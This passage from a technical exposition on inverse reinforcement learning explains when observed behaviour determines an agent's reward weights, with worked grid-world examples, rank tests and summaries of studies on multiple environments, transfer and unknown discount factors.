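Neither feature is a multiple of the other. But the last row is the shaping term for v = 1 in the mud and 0 in the dry state, so the combined matrix has rank 3 instead of 4. The policy determines only w_ends + 0.9 w_starts, which is −1.8 for all three rewards that the observer could not distinguish earlier.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) also assume linearly independent features, and still need a further rank condition even with demonstrations from two environments. They warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors. A program that uses estimated transition probabilities may therefore report that a list of features meets the condition when it would not with the exact probabilities.

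When moves always succeed, an equivalent test uses whole trajectories. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows that the behaviour then determines the differences in return between trajectories from the same start. Changing the weights by d therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged exactly when d·f(τ) is the same for every such trajectory τ, where f(τ) is the discounted total of the features. Each trajectory after the first adds at most one new equation, so determining three weights requires at least four trajectories from the same start.

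### Step costs and goal bonuses

A navigation reward often combines a cost for each step with a bonus for reaching the goal. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the journey ends when the agent enters the goal. One agent pays 1 for each step and receives no bonus. Another pays nothing for steps and receives a single bonus of 9 on the move that enters the goal. If the journey takes n moves, their returns are

step cost only: −(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = −10 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ

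goal bonus only: 9 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Journey | Step cost of 1 | Goal bonus of 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached in 2 moves | −1.9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Goal reached in 4 moves | −3.439 | 6.561 | 10 |
| Goal never reached | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The difference is 10 for every trajectory, so the two agents behave identically. A discounting agent moves quickly towards a bonus because the bonus loses value with each step, and this loss has the same effect as a penalty per step. The result also holds when moves can fail, because the two rewards differ by the shaping term with v = −10 in every state before the goal and v = 0 at the goal.

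In general, the behaviour determines only w_goal − 9w_step, where 9 is γ/(1 − γ). If the true weights are −1 per step and +20 for the goal, this quantity is 29. A goal weight of 29 with a step weight of 0 fits equally well, and so does a goal weight of 38 with a step weight of +1. The data therefore do not determine the sign of the step weight.

An observer could remove the ambiguity by deleting one of the two features. The unique answer is then a penalty of about 3.2 per step if only the step feature remains, or a bonus of 29 if only the goal feature remains. Both lists pass the test and fit the data perfectly, yet neither returns the true weights. The test can show that a list of features has a unique answer, but it cannot show whether the list is complete.

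With γ = 1 the trade-off disappears. The agent with the step penalty receives −2 for a two-move journey and −4 for a four-move journey, while the agent with the bonus receives 9 for both, so only the first agent has a reason to prefer the shorter route. If every journey reaches the goal, the bonus cancels, as it did on the muddy grid. The behaviour determines the step weight as long as some routes are longer than others and no other feature varies along with length. If some journeys can end at an exit that carries no bonus, the behaviour also determines the bonus, because the agent must choose between the goal and the exit.

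With a discount factor just below 1, the step cost and the bonus trade off again, at a steeper rate. At γ = 0.99, lowering the step cost by 0.1 and raising the bonus by 9.9 leaves the behaviour unchanged. In a task that never ends, the step feature adds the same constant to every reward, so behaviour does not determine its weight, whatever the other features are.

### Indicators for visiting a cell

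Suppose next that each state has its own indicator, so that the reward depends on the agent's state but not on its action. A change in these weights cannot be detected from behaviour only if v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is the same for every action. Since v(s) does not depend on the action, E[v(s′)] must also be the same for every action. If only constant functions v have this property, the behaviour determines the weights up to adding the same constant to all of them. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

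Rolland and colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easy to compute. They subtract one reference action's transition matrix from that of each other action and stack the differences. With n states, the stacked matrix must have rank n − 1. The two-state example has two actions, and each row of the difference is (1, −1), so the rank is 1 and the condition holds. The same condition applies to a full set of indicators for entering a state. A feature list that contains both "starts in" and "enters" for the same state always fails, as the two mud features did.

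When moves always succeed, Cao and colleagues have a simpler criterion. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can choose to go to either, or if a chain of such links connects them. The behaviour determines the visit weights up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked to each other.

A grid on which the agent must move to a neighbouring cell at every step fails this criterion. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, the agent can choose only among black cells from a white cell and only among white cells from a black one, so no white cell links to a black one. The colours alternate like the worker's day and night shifts, and an observer can shift reward between them in the same way without changing the behaviour. Letting the agent wait in just one cell fixes this, because from that cell it can choose between staying on one colour and moving to the other,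 which links the two groups.

The condition also fails when the agent has no influence over where it goes. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. An agent that receives 10 extra units of reward in one state behaves the same as an agent that receives equal reward in every state, since neither can affect which state comes next. Similarly, a driver cannot change whether it rains, so we cannot infer from driving data how much the driver dislikes rain. The data can reflect a penalty for driving in the rain, however, because the driver can avoid that penalty by stopping.

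In a task that never ends, indicators for all the cells add up to 1 on every move, so a full set always leaves at least a constant undetermined. Leaving out some cells can remove this ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested both choices on a 36-cell grid where the true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. With indicators for only the 20 boundary cells, the rank condition held and the algorithm recovered the reward almost perfectly. The condition failed with indicators for all 36 cells, and the recovered reward was slightly wrong. The demonstrator also faced limits on how often it could enter certain cells, and a full set of indicators can reproduce the effect of those limits.

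### Turns

The weight on turning is easier to determine than the weight on visiting a cell, provided that the agent can reach some crossing from two directions. Suppose it can arrive heading north or east, and can leave in either direction. Its position and heading after it leaves depend only on the direction it takes, so its prospects from then on don't depend on how it arrived. If the penalty for each turn is 2, an agent that arrives heading north loses 2 by leaving east, and one that arrives heading east loses 2 by leaving north. At temperature 1, the odds of leaving north rather than east are e⁴, or about 55, times as high for the northbound agent as for the eastbound one.

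Any mud, goal or extra distance beyond the crossing affects both agents equally and drops out of this ratio, so the behaviour determines the turn weight for any discount factor. The test gives the same result, because a change of d in the turn weight could be hidden only if v(northbound) − v(eastbound) equalled both −d, to fit the choice of leaving north, and +d, to fit the choice of leaving east, so d must be zero. Features that depend on the cell and the direction of travel do not change this, because they take the same value for both agents when they leave by the same exit. A feature for the agent's current heading does not change it either, because it takes the same value for both exits.

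The muddy grid has no such crossing. The agent reaches every cell before the goal from only one direction, so it never faces the same choice with two different headings. Changing the other weights can therefore have the same effect as the turn penalty, as a smaller mud penalty did in the earlier table.

Even with a crossing, the features may not determine the turn weight if another feature depends on both heading and action. For example, if the designer adds "goes straight on" to a list that already has "step" and "turn", the three are linearly dependent, because every step is either straight or a turn. The designer can fix this by removing one of the three.

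Using separate features for left and right turns can make their individual penalties impossible to determine. At the crossing described above, going from north to east is a right turn and going from east to north is a left turn, so the ratio of odds determines only the sum of the two penalties. Suppose a delivery robot can travel only north and east, starts out heading east and always enters the goal heading east. It must then make as many left turns as right turns. With γ = 1, a penalty of 2 for every turn produces the same behaviour as a penalty of 4 for left turns and none for right turns. Discounting can separate the two penalties, because each left turn comes before the matching right turn and the delay varies between routes.

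### One indicator for every state-action pair

If every state-action pair has its own indicator feature, F is the identity matrix and every shaping term is a weighted sum of features. The weights then have the full ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found for unrestricted rewards.

The weights can be undetermined well before this extreme. With 24 states and four moves, a stationary policy provides only 72 independent numbers, so it cannot determine more than 72 weights. Using fewer features makes the problem easier, as Rolland and colleagues point out, but no particular number of features guarantees that the weights can be determined. In the two-state example, a single policy provides two independent numbers but still does not determine the weights of the two mud features.

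### What a deadline adds

The test is stricter for a task with a known deadline and a reward that does not change over time. The function v can differ between steps, because the value of a state depends on how much time is left. But the same Fd must satisfy the equation at every step, and v must be zero once the deadline has passed.

On the last move there is no future value, so (Fd)(s,a) = v(s), and Fd can depend only on the state. This rules out any change that favours one action over another in a state the agent could be in on the last move. One move earlier, E[v(s′)] must also be the same for every action, which is the condition for visit indicators. Each earlier move adds a similar condition, whereas a stationary policy provides only one set of equations, however long the observer watches.

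A deadline therefore makes the step penalty distinguishable from the goal bonus, even with γ = 0.9. Suppose an agent is next to the goal with one move left. If each step has a penalty of 1 and there is no bonus, the agent is indifferent between entering the goal and going elsewhere, since it loses 1 either way. If steps have no penalty and the bonus is 9, it enters the goal almost every time.

Shehab and colleagues applied their version of the test to three five-by-five grids with a horizon of 15 moves. At first they did not restrict the reward to features. Each of the four moves succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it in place.

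On an open grid, the policy determined the reward for every state and action up to a constant, from any starting cell, but only if the agent could stay in the same cell. The chessboard argument explains why. If every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, the starting cell fixes the colour at each step, so a reward that depends only on colour adds the same total to every trajectory from that cell.

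Blocked cells also caused failures in two grids. In one, the agent started inside a strip that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, it started in the bottom left corner, and a wall forced it to travel up the left-hand column before it could go anywhere else. Both grids left more than a constant undetermined, and the rewards that could change without affecting the policy were those on the strip and in the column. The agent has to pass through the column, so a penalty there lowers the return of every journey equally.

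Shehab and colleagues then took the grid with the walled column and assumed that the reward depended on only two features, the distances to a burger joint and to a vehicle charging station. In three of the four placements of these landmarks that they tried, the policy determined both weights exactly, although without this assumption it had not determined the rewards in the column. The observer can infer the weights from choices made elsewhere on the grid, and the weights then determine the rewards in the column.

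Their calculation leaves a constant undetermined for the fourth placement, although they say that exact recovery is possible in all four. With two distance features, a constant can remain undetermined only if the landmarks are in opposite corners. The two distances then add up to 8 in every cell, so raising both weights by the same amount changes the reward by a constant. For example, weights of 3 and 1 on closeness to the landmarks produce the same behaviour as weights of −1 and −3, so an observer can tell which landmark the agent prefers but not whether it likes either of them.

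The test for unrestricted rewards runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so a designer could run such a test before collecting any demonstrations and move the landmarks if necessary. In Cao and colleagues' condition for deadlines, however, the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Looking for the simplest reward

A deadline helps only if the reward stays the same over time. If the reward can change at every step, each step adds its own unknown v and the ambiguity returns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study this harder case in *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*. They choose the simplest compatible reward, defined as either the one that changes the fewest times or the one that uses the fewest features.

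For the fewest changes, their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards. It extends the last interval as far as a single reward can explain the policy, then begins a new interval, and so on. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. To test it, they planted rewards that changed five times over 50 steps on a five-by-five grid, and repeated the experiment with ten different rewards:

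| Data | Average number of changes found | Agreement with the true intervals (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 trajectories | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The method works, but it needs millions of trajectories for a world of 25 cells. With less data it finds fewer changes, because it accepts any reward consistent with the estimated policy to within sampling error, and a larger error allows simpler rewards. An observer with 200,000 trajectories would conclude that the agent's preferences changed about once, when they had changed five times.

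Shehab, Tercan and Ozay try to find the fewest features without giving the program a list of them. They write the reward at each time step as a column of a matrix. If every column is a weighted sum of the same two features, the matrix has rank 2, so they look for the compatible reward matrix with the lowest rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard approximation. In their experiment, the true features were being at home and being at a source of water, and their weights drifted over time.

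The program recovered both features, but only after the researchers had aligned its output with the true ones. This step was necessary because many pairs of features can produce the same rewards. For example, "home" and "water" could be replaced by "home plus water" and "home minus water", with the weights adjusted to keep the rewards the same. An observer can learn the number of features from a low rank, but not which features they are, and so cannot use it to determine the penalty on a particular feature.

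The recovered reward did transfer well. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay trained policies on it in two new grids, one with blocked cells and one with "sticky" cells that usually held the agent in place. They then scored each policy by the log-likelihood it assigned to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward:

| Policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
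| Trained on the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, reused unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Trained on a reward from an earlier method for drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Trained on a maximum-entropy reward that is constant over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids, while the constant reward did worse than reusing the old policy. This comparison somewhat favours the low-rank method because the true weights drifted, and the constant reward could not follow them even though the researchers gave it the correct features.

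### Is simplicity evidence about the true reward?

If a reward that does not change over time fits an agent's policy, the observer has some reason to believe that the agent's preferences were stable. On the 25-cell grid with five actions and 50 steps, a policy can contain up to 5,000 independent numbers, while such a reward has only 125 values. Most policies do not fit any such reward, so a fit is unlikely to be a coincidence.

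This argument does not help choose among rewards that fit equally well. A penalty for starting a move in mud and a penalty for ending one there each use a single feature, so counting features gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Preferring simpler rewards can also lead an observer to the wrong one. The agent with γ = 0.9 has true weights of −1 per step and +20 for the goal. An observer who looks for the fewest features will explain its behaviour with a step penalty of 3.2 alone or a goal bonus of 29 alone, and will reject the true reward because it uses both. If the observer instead minimises the sum of the absolute weights, a common substitute for counting features, they will choose the step penalty because 3.2 is smaller than 29. But if the designer had defined the goal feature to equal 100 on arrival instead of 1, its weight would be 0.29 and the observer would choose the goal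 bonus. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the observer's choice depends on the designer's units.

The experiments don't show whether the rewards of people or firms are simple, because the researchers chose true rewards that were simple in the sense their methods assume. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay used rewards with few changes or few features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a grid where the true reward was zero in all but two cells. They found that limiting the sum of the absolute weights brought the estimate closer to the truth than limiting the sum of their squares, and they attribute the improvement to the first limit favouring rewards with many zeros. These results show that a preference for simplicity helps when the true reward is simple in the chosen features.

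An observer may have other reasons to leave a feature out. A courier's contract that pays a fixed fee per delivery and nothing for time or distance is a reason to include a delivery bonus, though the courier may still dislike long journeys. If the fee is known and the courier values money at a constant rate, the fee can also settle the trade-off between the bonus and the step cost. With γ = 0.9 and the bonus fixed at 20 units, the observed total of 29 implies a step cost of 1.

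## Proofs about several environments and transfer

An observer rarely knows a fee or a toll that would settle such a trade-off. It may be easier to watch someone pursue the same reward in changed circumstances. In the two-state example, three different rewards gave an agent the same 14% chance of choosing mud. Suppose the observer also watches a more impatient agent, with a discount factor of 0.5, or an agent in a place where the mud is sticky and half of all attempts to leave it fail. Each charge or bonus depends on the move the agent chooses, whether or not the move succeeds. The table shows how often an agent in the dry state chooses mud at temperature 1:

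| Reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9, sticky mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for choosing mud | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Charge for starting a move in mud | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| Bonus for entering mud, larger charge for leaving | 14% | 45% | 1% |

Either change separates the three rewards. The impatient agent gives less weight to penalties that come one move later. In sticky mud, the agent may incur those penalties several times before it gets out.

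### Two equations for one reward

In Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward, λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], each environment has its own v, because being in the mud is worse where the mud is sticky. But there is only one reward, so the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for the 2n values of v₁ and v₂. Adding a constant to every reward leaves both policies unchanged. Cao and colleagues proved that if the equations leave no other freedom, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. If the equations have no solution, the two demonstrators did not share a reward, or the observer has the wrong model of how they choose.

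Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a program can run. For each action a, the test places I − γ₁T₁ᵃ next to I − γ₂T₂ᵃ, where T₁ᵃ and T₂ᵃ are the two environments' matrices of transition probabilities under a. Stacking these blocks for all the actions gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the mud example the rank is 3, as required, whether the second environment has a different discount factor or sticky mud.

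In one experiment, Rolland and colleagues gave each cell of a 100-cell grid its own reward and added a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. They computed the policies of two agents with a discount factor of 0.9. A step to a random neighbouring cell replaced one agent's move 20% of the time and the other's 40% of the time. This difference was enough to pass the test, and they recovered the reward, up to a constant, from the two policies. The method also worked when the agents had the same randomness but different discount factors.

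If only the discount factor changes, the test reduces to the condition under which a single policy determines the rewards for visiting each state. A grid on which the agent must move to a neighbouring cell at every step therefore still fails. Rolland and colleagues' grid passed because an agent that walks into the edge stays in place.

These proofs assume that r(s,a) is the same in both environments, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose a step along the slippery log from the earlier example now ends in mud half the time instead of one time in ten. If the agent's penalty for landing in mud is 5, the expected penalty for that step rises from 0.5 to 2.5. This changes r(s,a) even though the agent's preferences are the same, so an observer who overlooks the change will look for a single r(s,a) that does not exist.

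The observer may also have to estimate the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues show how large the matrix's second-smallest singular value must then be for the test to remain valid. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the threshold is ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

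### Features and the cost of investment

When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the unknowns are v₁, v₂ and the d weights. Rolland and colleagues add d columns to the matrix, along with rows that require the reward to match the features. A rank of 2|S| + d determines every weight exactly. If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the rank is at most 2|S| + d − 1, and at that rank the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

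They tried this on a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital k and a productivity shock z, each with 20 levels, which gives 400 states. The firm chooses among 20 investment rates a, and its capital depreciates at a rate δ. The two environments differ in how volatile the shock is. Without features, the matrix has rank 552, well short of the 799 needed. The true reward, however, has only three features:

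| Feature | Formula | True weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | z((1 − δ)k + ak)^θ | 1 |
| Capital after depreciation | (1 − δ)k | 1 |
| Investment | ak | −1 |

The exponent θ makes the returns to capital diminish. The weight of −1 is a penalty, since the firm pays 1 for each unit it invests. With these features the rank is 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, so the two policies determine all three weights exactly. Rolland and colleagues confirmed this numerically.

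The result is probably more fragile than the rank suggests. Next period's capital is k′ = (1 − δ)k + ak, the sum of the last two features. If capital could take any value, the shaping term k − γk′ would be a weighted sum of those two features. It would be the same in both environments if they share a discount factor, because the volatility of the shock does not affect how capital accumulates. With γ = 0.9 and 10% depreciation, for example, a firm with weights (1, 0.77, 0), which invests for free but gains less from its capital, would behave the same as a firm with weights (1, 1, −1), which pays for its investment.

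So the full rank probably comes from rounding capital to 20 levels and limiting its range. With a finer grid and estimated policies, the investment penalty could become very hard to determine. A second firm with a different discount factor would be more useful than one with a more volatile shock, because it would separate the two sets of weights even without the rounding.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

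Without features, the rank falls short partly because the firm cannot influence the productivity shock. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes any such variable, whose next value depends only on its current value, no number of demonstrators can determine an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

Even watching drivers in both a wet city and a dry one would therefore not reveal how much they dislike rain, because drivers cannot change the weather. Rolland and colleagues point out that customer demand and stock-market fluctuations raise the same problem.

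The ambiguity affects only the part of the reward that depends on the variable alone, so a short list of features can remove it. This happened for the firm because no weighted sum of the three features depends only on the shock.

### Choosing the environments

On the muddy grid, the path of an exactly optimal agent showed only that the mud penalty was at least 8, the reward lost by taking the detour. An observer who can change the grid can also find an upper bound by lengthening the detour until the agent goes through the mud instead. If that happens when the detour would lose 10 in reward, the penalty is between 8 and 10.

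Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general procedure for rewards that depend on the state. They first assume that the observer can choose any transition probabilities. The observer pairs up the states and sets the transitions so that in each state one action keeps the agent there and another moves it to the partner state. The agent's choices show which state in each pair it prefers. The observer then repeats this with the preferred states, halving the number of candidates each time, until only the best state is left. The same method finds the worst state.

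In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 30% of the way down from the best to the worst. The observer finds the indifference points by repeatedly halving the range of possible α values, for all states at once. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. For 100 states and an error of 1%, about 20 experiments are enough.

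The result determines the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which Amin and Singh regard as a choice of units. They call this ambiguity representational, and they use the same term for the fact that an agent with no preferences could imitate any other agent. They call ambiguity experimental if further experiments could remove it. The procedure removes all experimental ambiguity, to any chosen accuracy, but it requires an agent that is exactly optimal in some very strange environments.

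In practice, an experimenter can usually choose only from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x, and a single maze isn't enough to tell whether it also values a cell y on the way. In a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y instead, which shows that y is rewarding and limits how much better x can be. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that chooses as the next maze the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of reward functions. If the best possible strategy reduces this volume by some amount in n experiments, the number of experiments the greedy rule needs to come within ε of that reduction is about n times a logarithmic factor.

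They also measured the error in rewards inferred from a single maze. On a ten-by-ten grid, one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried more than a thousand combinations of a maze and a setting for Ng and Russell's selection heuristic. Even with the best combination, the largest error in any cell averaged more than 5.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same choice with soft-optimal demonstrators, limited data and a reward that is linear in known features. Their algorithm cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights, then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would add the most information. They prove that the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion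 to the number of trajectories. After the initial cycle, the rate depends on how many independent combinations of weights the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments.

In an experiment with 100 random mazes, selecting mazes this way from the start did as well with 20 trajectories as cycling did with 100. The algorithm often selected unsolvable mazes. When walls block off every goal but leave open space, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all reachable cells.

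For environments outside the available set, their bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It covers combinations of weights that matter in the new environment but that none of the available ones reveal. Villin and colleagues tested this on 1,000 new, randomly generated environments after 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten:

| Method | Worst loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen for information from the start | 12.6 |
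| IRL, cycling through the environments | 19.6 |
| Copying the demonstrator's policy from one environment | 20.0 |
| IRL from one environment | 24.4 |

In this test, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse than copying the policy. The reward transferred better than the policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although better transfer is the usual argument for IRL.

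### Recovering a policy without recovering the reward

An observer who only wants to train an agent for a particular new environment does not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward that fits the demonstrations from environments 1 and 2 produces the right policy in environment 3 if every reward change that leaves the demonstrators' policies unchanged also leaves the policy in environment 3 unchanged. Otherwise, at least one reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but produces a suboptimal policy in environment 3. When the condition holds, watching a demonstrator in environment 3 would teach the observer nothing new about the reward. In the rank test, this means that adding environment 3 to the matrix raises its rank by exactly |S|.

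The investment model meets this condition even without features. The reward has many undetermined dimensions, yet the policies under shock volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 are enough to predict the policy under a volatility of 0.6. The ambiguity does not affect this prediction because the firm still cannot control the shock and capital still accumulates in the same way.

Other changes would expose the difference between the two sets of weights that the smooth version of the model could not separate. Suppose lower interest rates raise the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95. Apart from the sales it generates, a unit of capital is then worth 0.75 per period under the true weights, after subtracting the costs of maintaining it and of buying it, the latter spread over time. Under the other weights, which make investment free, it is worth only 0.69, so an observer using them would predict too little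 investment.

Rolland and colleagues found a similar pattern on a grid with wind. The wind blew in one of four directions at each step, independently of what the agent did, so no number of demonstrators could determine the reward. Each additional demonstrator with a different distribution of winds narrowed the reward down, up to the fourth. More than four added nothing, and the inferred reward produced the correct policy under a new distribution of winds. The authors conjecture that four demonstrators were enough because there were four wind directions.

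Behaviour under two discount factors in one environment can also be enough to predict behaviour under any third. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an action that commutes with all the others, meaning that the order of the two actions doesn't affect where the agent ends up. On an open grid, for example, going north and then east leads to the same cell as going east and then north. They also give a three-state example without this property in which the prediction fails. The property isn't necessary, however, because their grid passed the test even though actions don't always commute at its edges.

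Transfer to every possible environment requires much more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a theorem from their 2023 paper on constrained IRL, in which demonstrators also obey limits such as how often they may enter a cell. The theorem covers any range of environments that allows every transition probability to vary a little. Exact transfer to all of them is possible if and only if the observer can determine the reward up to a constant. A single demonstrator is therefore not enough unless the observer restricts the reward, for example to a suitable list of features.

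The mud example shows why exact transfer can't be expected even over a narrow range of environments. If only 1% of attempts to leave the mud fail, instead of half, the three rewards give a 14.2%, 14.0% and 13.8% chance of choosing mud. Transfer is no longer exact, but the policies differ only slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper proves more generally that the loss has a bound that stays small when the new environment is close enough to the original.

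### Why nearly identical environments help little

By the same numbers, slightly sticky mud is a poor choice for the second environment. The pair passes the rank test, so exact policies would determine the reward, but telling 14.2% from 14.0% with 95% reliability would take about half a million observed choices. If half of all attempts failed, the observer would instead have to tell 14% from 5%, which would take about a hundred.

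Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which a learner could mistake the reward for its opposite. The demonstrator receives a reward of 1 for each step spent in the good one of two states. In the first environment, its actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second, they matter only in the bad state, where one action raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. Yet the reversed reward, −1 for each step in the good state, fits the first demonstrator perfectly and the second with a small error that shrinks along with β.

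In their third environment, an agent in the good state can choose to stay or leave. At a temperature of 1, an agent with the true reward leaves 34% of the time, while an agent trained on the reversed reward leaves 64%.

To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use angles. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace of the possible rewards. Two such subspaces always share the constant rewards, so the first angle between them is zero. The second angle, θ, shows how close they come to sharing another direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank test fails. Suppose both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward. The loss in any new environment is then at most proportional to

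ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

When θ is small, halving it quadruples the bound. Cao and colleagues had warned that sampling errors matter more when the equations for v₁ and v₂ are close to having extra solutions, and this formula quantifies the effect.

How the bound scales is more useful than its numerical value. For soft-optimal demonstrators, the bound grows exponentially with the largest reward divided by the temperature, and with 1/(1 − γ). If the largest reward equals the temperature and γ = 0.9, it includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their constants describe the worst case and might be improved.

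Their experiment supports the general pattern. They recovered rewards from two demonstrators on a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. They varied the probability that the wind pushed the agent an extra step from 1% to 100%. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. With stronger winds, the inferred reward also came closer to the true one and transferred better to both a south wind and a windless grid where the actions had swapped directions.

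It is therefore best to collect demonstrations in two very different environments. A reward inferred from a single environment is safest to use in a very similar one.

### Unknown discount factors

The results so far assume that the observer knows each demonstrator's discount factor. Suppose the observer knows that the only penalty is for starting a move in mud, and sees one agent choose mud 14% of the time and another 27%. A penalty of 2 explains this if their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. A penalty of 4 explains it equally well if they are 0.45 and 0.25. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would choose mud 14% of the time if trained on a penalty of 2, but 3% of the time if trained on a penalty of 4.

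In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study demonstrators who share a reward and an environment but have different, unknown discount factors. Their example is doctors who differ in how quickly they try to take patients off a ventilator. They show that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factors may find no reward that reproduces all the policies, or may find a unique reward that reproduces them but is wrong. The second outcome is more dangerous because the observer could not detect the error from the fit.

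More demonstrators make it less likely that a reward will fit with the wrong discount factors. Each demonstrator adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown per state plus their own discount factor. Yao and colleagues tried all combinations of discount factors between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, in three small environments with three demonstrators each. Only the true combination allowed any reward to reproduce all three policies. This calculation used exact policies. They note that more combinations fit when an algorithm matches the demonstrators only to within a tolerance.

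With two demonstrators, by contrast, every pair of discount factors they tried had a unique reward that reproduced both policies in a toy environment where agents trade off the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. When they tested these rewards on new tasks, about 40% had a generalisation error above 0.5. For comparison, the rewards their two algorithms learned from three demonstrators in the same environment had average errors of 0.009 and 0.21.

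The 40% is a share of the assumed pairs of discount factors, each of which contributes one reward. A pair such as 0.02 and 0.03 counts as much as 0.90 and 0.95, although few observers would consider the first pair plausible for a doctor. The 40% is therefore the probability of a bad reward only for an observer who picks a pair at random in this one environment. An observer with good evidence about the discount factors could face a much smaller risk, but the fit can't provide that evidence because it was perfect for every pair.

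## Worked cases of penalties for acts never observed

An observer who knows the discount factor may still have no example of the act whose penalty matters most. Careful drivers rarely crash, so recordings of their driving contain little direct evidence of how much they would give up to avoid one.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and an unknown penalty c for each turn, with no discounting. It can reach its goal in six steps with three turns or in eight steps with one turn, so the total penalties are 6 + 3c and 8 + c. If an exactly optimal robot takes the longer route, c must be at least 1. Values of 2, 10 and 1,000 are all equally consistent with that choice.

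Suppose that on a new map one extra turn saves five steps. A robot with a turn penalty of 2 makes the turn, while a robot with a turn penalty of 10 walks the five extra steps. The observer cannot predict the robot's choice from its behavior on the first map.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, teach people what a robot values by lengthening a detour around mud, as in the earlier muddy-grid example. The robot makes a two-action detour on one map but goes through the mud on the next, where the detour would take four actions. The penalty for mud is therefore between two and four times the penalty for an action (the true value is three), and the upper bound is known only because the robot entered the mud.

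The same is true in general. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Ng and Russell's inequalities for an exactly optimal demonstrator in terms of feature expectations, with one for each alternative it passed up:

w·(μ_demonstrator − μ_alternative) ≥ 0.

If an indicator feature never occurs in the demonstrations, its entry in μ_demonstrator is zero, and its entry in the difference is zero or negative. A larger penalty then makes every inequality easier to satisfy, so the inequalities can give a lower bound on the penalty but never an upper bound. The turn penalty also has no upper bound, because the robot chose the route with the fewest turns.

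### Armstrong's rocket

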